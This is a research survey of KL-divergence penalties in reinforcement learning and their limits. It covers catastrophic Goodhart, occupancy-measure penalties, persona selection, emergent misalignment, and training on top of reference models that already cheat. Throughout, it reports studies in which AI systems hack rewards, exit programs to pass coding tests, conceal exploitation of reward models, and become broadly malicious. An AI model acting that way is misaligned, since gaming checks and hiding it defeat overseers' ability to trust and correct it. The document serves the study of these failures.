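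A simpler problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far apart. Suppose a trusted person never sends a certain email, and an imitator sends it 0.1% of the time. KL(person || imitator) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Imitation training keeps KL(person || imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy || imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy || person).

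Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability. They see the danger in optimizing against the imitator's uncertainty, not in imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival.

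### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, a reinforcement-learning agent wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. The base model was also the reference policy. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

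The usual per-token penalty was difficult to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a hard KL budget for the whole conversation into the agent's network and raised it gradually to 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few turns. After several empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and also added divergence mostly once. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent couldn't ensure that every reply was empty, but it used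 almost the whole budget making empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

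Making conversations longer without raising the budget lowered the average divergence per token, but it did not make the teacher behave more normally. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence, which is sound advice whenever the reference has memory.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can adopt a behavior that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore their students in even that small a share of training conversations. If they are right, the model overestimated how often this happens and the agent exploited the error. But they did not check the training data, and scraped transcripts with missing text could make silent teachers more common online than in classrooms.

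The experiment was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. They acknowledge that it doesn't test their claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. Still, the result shows that a seemingly tight budget can allow a lasting change for the worse.

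### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, based on an imitator that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives left 60% and right 40%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 40% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 10%.

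If the correct hypothesis is in the set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL budget is at least as strict as it would be with the person as the reference. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that might take an action the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

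The method requires people to be available to answer, especially at first. The probability of asking falls over time, quickly enough that the sum of its cubes stays finite. But the method is computationally intractable, and nobody has tested it on a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in the ensemble could miss the same hypothesis.

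The remedy could also rule out useful behavior. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Curing malaria might require steps that no person would take, even though people could easily recognize and reward the result. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and say that their approach aims for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than the best possible performance.

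### Whether an RL prior would be stricter

Cohen and colleagues tested only an imitation prior, so any answer for RL priors is an inference. Suppose a first round of training starts from an imitator, uses coefficient β and reaches its optimum. Let p be the probability of a behavior under the imitator, R its return in the first round and V the soft value of that round. By the exponential formula, adopting the behavior in a later round costs

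log(1/p) + ( V − R )/β

If the imitator gives a teacher's silence a probability of 1 in 22,000, silence carries a penalty of 10 nats. If the first round used β = 0.1 and reached a soft value of 0.9, and silence earned 0.5, the penalty would rise to 14 nats once the trained policy became the reference. If silence had earned more than 0.9, the penalty would have fallen below 10 nats. A reward-trained reference therefore penalizes behavior that scored badly more than the imitator does, and penalizes behavior that scored well less, including any exploit of a faulty reward.

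The formula describes only situations that the first round reached. In other situations, a network that started as an imitator probably keeps much of the imitator's uncertainty, so after a new event it could switch behavior with little KL penalty, as before.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a policy trained on reward from scratch, because that training doesn't make the policy keep some probability on every simple hypothesis about a demonstrator. But a default policy distilled from such policies is an imitator, and the trained policies are its demonstrators. These teachers can supply targets for any state, but in states where they weren't queried, the default may still give probability to actions they would never take. An RL prior could therefore be much stricter than an imitation prior in the states its training covered, but not reliably stricter in other states.

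### When rare rewards are enormous

The mixture bound gives the KL penalty for a behavior but not its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward equal to an outcome's true value plus an occasionally enormous error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

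A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the reference by obtaining a huge reward very rarely. Suppose the reference exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises this probability to 10/t. These rare outcomes contribute at least 10 to the average reward. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability from one in a billion to 1%, which produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, the same contribution requires only 0.0003 nats. If the reference probability instead fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence would be near 10 nats at both thresholds.

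If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, such a policy can earn an enormous reward while achieving no more true value than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No positive β prevents it, because the normalizing sum Z in the exponential formula is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

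With light tails, however, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without bound.

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but can be large only for middling outcomes. Selecting for very high reward then favors middling outcomes whose errors happen to be large and positive. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models in their own tests appeared to be light-tailed.

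Those tests used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best text 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and later reward models may differ.

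Rewards with upper and lower limits, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, can't cause this failure, but the limits may cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward stops at some maximum has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond it. Catastrophic Goodhart shows which policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that which one training finds depends on how learning proceeds. They conclude more broadly that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

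### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

In control tasks, a slight change in actions can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalizing differences in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

A construction from one of their proofs shows why. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance per step of leaving it permanently. A new policy raises this to 2%. The divergence at each step in that state is only 0.004 nats, but with γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted share of time there drops from 50% to 34%. The discounted total penalty is 0.13 nats. If both leaving probabilities and 1 − γ were 100 times smaller, the total penalty would still be about 0.13 nats, but the difference in reward could be 100 times as large, because reward accumulates over time and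 the penalty for the switch does not, as with the left and right turns.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. The two may disagree completely elsewhere. They prove that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r

Proxy and true gains are both measured in standard deviations under the reference. The chi-squared divergence χ² between occupancy measures is the average, under the policy, of the ratio of its occupancy to the reference's, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any improvement. Penalties on action differences provably can't give such a guarantee in general, for KL and a broad family of related divergences.

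The experiments used four control environments. In the traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and agents trained without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps, which let cars already on the highway go faster. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin over patients' health. In a small grid world, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered.

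| Median true reward | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL between state-action occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² between state-action occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
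| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. But on the glucose and pandemic tasks, the agent trained with the action penalty performed only about as well as the reference, while the occupancy penalties allowed real improvement, especially on glucose. These results use the best coefficient for each method, chosen by true reward, which developers normally can't observe. Occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of coefficients, which is probably more useful in practice.

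For language models, KL penalties on actions and on states are the same. Every sequence of tokens leads to its own state, so a difference in states is the accumulated difference in actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as models use tools and hold longer conversations. Whether it does depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the probabilities of the tool's outputs cancel from the likelihood ratio and the two penalties remain equal. The penalties differ if the state is coarser, such as the contents of a database after the model has finished.

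Penalizing divergence in coarser descriptions of the text might also catch behavior that a token-level penalty misses. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating. In the discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter suggests penalizing unusual behavior at several scales, including in summaries of the text. The divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between texts, since different texts can share a summary, but developers could give the summary penalty a much larger coefficient. Neither comment reports an experiment.

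The choice of χ² over KL also matters. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs imply that the average proxy reward can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations, so a χ² penalty blocks the mechanism behind catastrophic Goodhart whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference. In their RLHF experiment, χ² did slightly better than KL, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. The reference scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

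### Separating cheating from improvement

Agents trained with an occupancy penalty can still reach states that the reference never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trace this to the network used to estimate the penalty. That network learns to tell the agent's states from the reference's, and the original method updated it too little. More updates greatly reduced visits to those states. The paper also trains agents against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which improved worst-case results while keeping true reward competitive. This approach still requires choosing the correlation, and there is no established way to do so.

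A better estimate doesn't help if the best policy that doesn't hack the reward is far from the reference. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference, a policy that had learned to hack the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty coefficient would give the policy trained on the true reward the highest penalized score. With a KL penalty on occupancy and policies that usually took their best action, such a coefficient existed in 40% and 50% of runs in two of the worlds and in none in the other two. With a χ² penalty, the shares were 60%, 40%, 30% and 0%.

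This test shows that distance from a safe reference can be a poor guide to which changes are harmful. *MONA* (2025) likewise notes that the distance a KL penalty measures has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. It adds that the right penalty strength is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the cheating. The test ranks three finished policies, so it doesn't show that penalized training would fail to find some other good policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato world, such training did find one.

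The total amount of cheating can rise even when the penalty works as intended on every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that cheats and correct responses keep their relative proportions on each prompt, but this does not hold across a set of prompts. Suppose the reference passes the check 90% of the time on one prompt, always honestly, and 1% of the time on another, always by cheating. Cheats then make up about 1% of its accepted responses. As β approaches zero, the policy passes every time on both prompts, and half of its accepted responses are cheats. Its KL divergence from the reference on the second prompt is only 4.6 nats.

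A strong enough penalty can stop cheating by stopping most learning. In the coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty cheated 49.8% of the time when tested with the kind of system prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty reduced cheating to zero under every prompt, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

Developers can instead build the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty, since optimizing the reward no longer pushed them toward overrated responses.

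## What fine-tuning can select from each kind of prior

A KL penalty preserves a reference policy's bad behaviors as strongly as its good ones. Two references can therefore produce very different agents even if a given departure incurs the same penalty in nats under both. A model of human text has learned from a huge number of people with different goals and norms, while a default policy distilled from several tasks has learned only how to solve those tasks.

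### Mixtures of people and mixtures of tasks

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares pretraining to learning to predict what a set of cameras will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training data. To predict a page well, the model has to infer hidden facts about its origin, including who wrote it. A prompt conditions the model on some text having appeared, and the model continues as the likely author would. The paper counts reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning, which agrees with the Bayesian reading of the exponential formula.

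The formula shows how such selection works. Suppose the reference is a mixture in which component i has weight pᵢ. After training to the penalized optimum, its weight is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ Zᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ Zⱼ, where Zᵢ is the average of exp( r/β ) over component i's responses

Fine-tuning gives more weight to components whose usual behavior earns more reward. Suppose a model answers medical questions as a careful doctor 99.9% of the time and as a malicious one 0.1% of the time. The careful doctor gives harmful advice in 0.1% of answers, and the malicious one in 90%. If harmful advice earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the malicious doctor's weight rises to 46%. Supervised training has a similar effect if it works like Bayes' rule. One harmful example raises the weight to 47%, and a second from the same doctor raises it to 99.9%. By the mixture bound, switching to the malicious doctor adds at most 6.9 nats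 to the KL divergence over a whole conversation.

The same arithmetic applies to a default policy distilled from several jobs, since rewarding moves typical of one job raises that job's weight.

The exact optimum is determined separately for each prompt, and it keeps the reference's probabilities on prompts with no reward. It therefore doesn't explain why training on medical questions would change a model's answers about money. In a real network, training on one topic can change answers on the other if one internal variable, such as what kind of person is speaking, affects both.

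### Evidence that post-training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this is roughly what happens in AI assistants. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

Much of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after they trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests and it began expressing a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. If the user asks for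 insecure code, supplying it isn't evidence of malice, and training on the same code produces much less bad behavior elsewhere. Developers call this change to the training prompts inoculation prompting.

Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) found an internal feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active in misaligned versions of the model. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature makes misaligned answers more common, and weakening it makes them less common. Anthropic found that a direction associated with being an AI assistant already exists in base models, where it is linked to therapists, consultants and coaches.

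Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is good evidence that the content of an imitation prior affects the assistant that fine-tuning produces, whether or not "persona" is the right name for what post-training selects.

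### Objections to the account

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their experiments fits it poorly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task the model usually prefers and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had the coin land on the side leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many such prompts, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Learning more about the Assistant's character should not affect a user's coin flip, so post-training had changed more than that character.

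Post-training may also create abilities and goals that no persona had. Networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue goals without having read any text, and Marks and colleagues accept that these goals can't come from personas. They expect much longer reinforcement learning to make such goals more likely in language models, although they did not notice the persona account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether a model is best described as a predictor after RLHF.

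Emergent misalignment is less regular than the account might suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but largely because response lengths differed. When lengths were matched, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat frequently without becoming broadly malicious. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that a tendency to cheat spread across problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Models trained on human text therefore don't all respond the same way to the same narrow training.

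### What a task mixture can leave out

A default policy distilled from tasks may not contain any behavior that follows a norm the rewards leave out. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner collects dust slightly faster with its motor at full power, and none of its jobs penalizes noise. All its task policies will then be noisy at night, and so will the default. Developers could add a reward for being quiet, but the default contains no quiet behavior for that reward to select. The robot would have to discover how to be quiet by trial and error, and this would not help it learn to close doors gently.

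In human text, considerate people do both, and a model trained on that text learns which behaviors tend to go together. A few examples of one behavior can therefore make others more likely. This could also explain part of the driving result, in which half an hour of human data led cars to yield at intersections although the reward did not include yielding. But that experiment applied the human penalty throughout training, so it shows that an imitation prior can supply a missing norm, not that a few examples can select one.

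The same property makes the human mixture riskier, because it can contain malicious characters, such as a malicious doctor, and fine-tuning on bad solutions to one task can make them more likely. A task mixture need not contain any such characters for fine-tuning to select. It can contain harmful behavior only if that behavior earned reward, was a side effect of behavior that did, or remained because training was incomplete.

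### A penalty against emergent misalignment

If narrow training makes a bad character more likely, penalizing divergence from the original, safe model might prevent this. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four sets of 5,400 examples: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The loss was the usual supervised training loss plus β times the divergence from the original model, computed on the same examples.

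GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' answers to 24 general questions and to 30 new questions on the training subject. An ideal defense would eliminate misaligned answers to the general questions while keeping the narrow behavior, because a method that blocks the narrow behavior may also block useful learning. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with one run per dataset at each setting.

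| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

At β = 0.03, the KL penalty removed over 40% of the broad misalignment while the model learned nearly as much of the narrow behavior. The tradeoff was better on insecure code, where broad misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.5% and the narrow behavior only from 51.6% to 50.2%. On the other subjects, removing almost all the broad misalignment also removed much of the narrow learning. The pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model, where a penalty of β = 0.1 reduced broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% and narrow misalignment from 44.4% to 18.7%.

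The penalty probably did more than slow learning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and subject, and none improved general alignment without a higher training loss.

The penalty impeded harmless learning much more in some tests than in others. In one test, Kaczér and colleagues changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times. Ordinary fine-tuning got 30% to 38% of these problems right. With β = 0.1, the model scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty did not lower the score, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it.

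The complete failure on the swapped symbols is surprising. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the new model gives that token a 69% probability under a policy-first penalty, or 91% under a reference-first one. An answer with several such tokens would be right less often, but the optimum still allows substantial learning. Training for only one pass through the data may have contributed to the failure.

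They also tried the penalty during reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, with a smaller model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3. At β = 1, it fell to 61%. This experiment measured only how much the penalty limited learning, so the evidence that the penalty prevents emergent misalignment comes from supervised training.

### Penalizing changes outside the new task

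A penalty computed on bad medical advice directly opposes learning that advice and only indirectly protects answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér and colleagues got a better tradeoff by mixing 5% ordinary, harmless requests, answered by the original model, into the training data. Broad misalignment averaged 2.4%, and narrow misalignment was 37.2%, slightly higher than with no defense.

This method is close to a KL penalty. Training on responses sampled from a reference minimizes the same cross-entropy as kickstarting, so on average it has the same gradient as a reference-first penalty. But it constrains the model on ordinary requests and not on the new task, much as the penalty on stored states did for the robot arm. The most effective method in the study also added 5% harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model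 did. It reduced broad misalignment to 1.0% with no loss of narrow learning. However, with either kind of added data, about 13% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the KL penalty at β = 0.1.

*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, applied an explicit KL penalty to about 300 safe examples while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Of the seven defenses it compared, this penalty and a method that learns from pairs of good and bad answers gave the best tradeoffs. Simply adding the safe examples to the training data made general alignment slightly worse.

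The penalty's examples must be close to the behavior they are meant to protect. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong, including about capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting users about capitals did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors; only examples of correcting users about divisors did. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a reference-first penalty to safety examples and argues that the original model's full token probabilities contain more information than a standard refusal. But those probabilities still protect little beyond the situations the examples cover.

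The protection also may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues showing that even a little further training without the penalty lets misalignment spread again.

Standard tests can also miss the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% safe conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as a Python string. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 safe examples also left misalignment that code-related prompts could trigger. Dubiński and colleagues interpret such results as the model learning different personas for different contexts. The paper's main experiments cover added safe data, later safe training and inoculation prompting, so they do not show whether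 a KL penalty would hide misalignment in the same way. But they weaken the case for preferring added data when that case rests only on answers to general questions.

### References that have already learned to cheat

A KL penalty toward a model that cheats makes the cheating harder to remove. If a first round of training makes an exploit nearly certain and developers then correct the reward, honest answers are rare under the reference model and become common again only if β is low enough. If the later reward is the same for cheating and honesty, the exploit stays as common as before at any β. Resetting the reference during a long training run could therefore preserve an exploit nobody had noticed.

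A 2025 experiment at Anthropic shows how later training can leave such behavior in place. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that safety training on chat-style prompts then produced good behavior in chat-style tests, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The experiment didn't test a KL penalty toward the cheating model. Such a penalty would also have helped keep the old behavior in place, since it favors the reference model's behavior wherever it applies.

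Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that could serve as the reference in a direct test. It was trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it does so. Researchers could fine-tune it on an unrelated task, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point, and compare how much of the exploitation remains at the same gain in reward.

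Imitation can also introduce exploits. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat on coding tests, including exiting the program before the tests ran. These exploits then appeared in 25% to 30% of the models' answers to general questions about cheating, up from 0% to 7% before. Without hints, the trained models used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never did. After reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, both Olmo models cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Training on descriptions of the exploits was thus enough to let later reward training reinforce them, at least in one family of models.

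In other runs, Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt, told the models not to use them, and varied β, the weight of the KL penalty toward the starting model, from 0 to 0.02. All four models learned to cheat at most of the β values tested. The penalty had an inconsistent effect on broader misalignment. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

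With the KL penalty, models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. Follow-up runs with more random seeds, including some on a Qwen model, showed the same effect. This may be because the starting model would also reason honestly, so honest reasoning adds little divergence, and the exploit may need only a few unusual tokens. The penalty can therefore keep a model's written reasoning close to the starting model's while doing less to prevent cheating.

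*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* trained 11 models in three environments and found that earlier safety training could make harmful behavior less or more common, depending on the environment's design.

### Variety without human data

Reward training can also produce several styles of behavior, as when Rowe and colleagues trained cautious and aggressive drivers. A default policy distilled from such drivers, without access to their reward weights, would mix their driving styles. Suppose cautious drivers yield 95% of the time, aggressive ones yield 20%, and the two are equally common. After seeing a car yield twice, a default policy with memory would give the cautious style a probability of 96%. If cautious drivers also keep larger gaps, it would predict a larger gap from this car. One behavior would then help select another, as in the persona account, without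 any human data.

But these styles differ only in ways that the designers' reward terms made possible, and variety that arises by accident may not be useful. A mixture of the football players trained without drill priors would let later training select among bad habits, such as rolling across the pitch. Training with many kinds of partner would probably widen the repertoire of an agent like DORA, which learned Diplomacy only from copies of itself, because the agent would have to recognize a partner's convention and respond to it. All these experiments measured how well agents drove or played, not whether later training could select a style from a prior distilled from the whole population.

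Fine-tuning may be able to select behavior from any sufficiently diverse prior, meaning one that contains many consistent ways of behaving and can infer which is in use. Human text would then be just a convenient source of that diversity. People's norms presumably developed partly through rewards and punishments from many partners, so a rich enough society of artificial agents might develop comparable norms.

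The opposing view is that human data supplies norms that no practical set of rewards would reproduce. Designers can vary only the reward terms they think to include, such as a penalty for collisions. The driving result partly supports this view, but the comparison was with self-play under one simple reward, not with a population trained on many rewards and partners.

A fairer experiment would train one prior on human drivers and another on a varied population of reward-trained agents, matching the two for the situations they cover and the variety of their actions. Researchers would then fine-tune an agent from each prior, rewarding a single courteous act, such as letting another car merge, and measure whether the agent became more courteous in other situations. If diversity is enough, both agents should improve about equally. If human data adds something more, the agent with the human prior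 should also show forms of courtesy that none of the population's rewards had encouraged.
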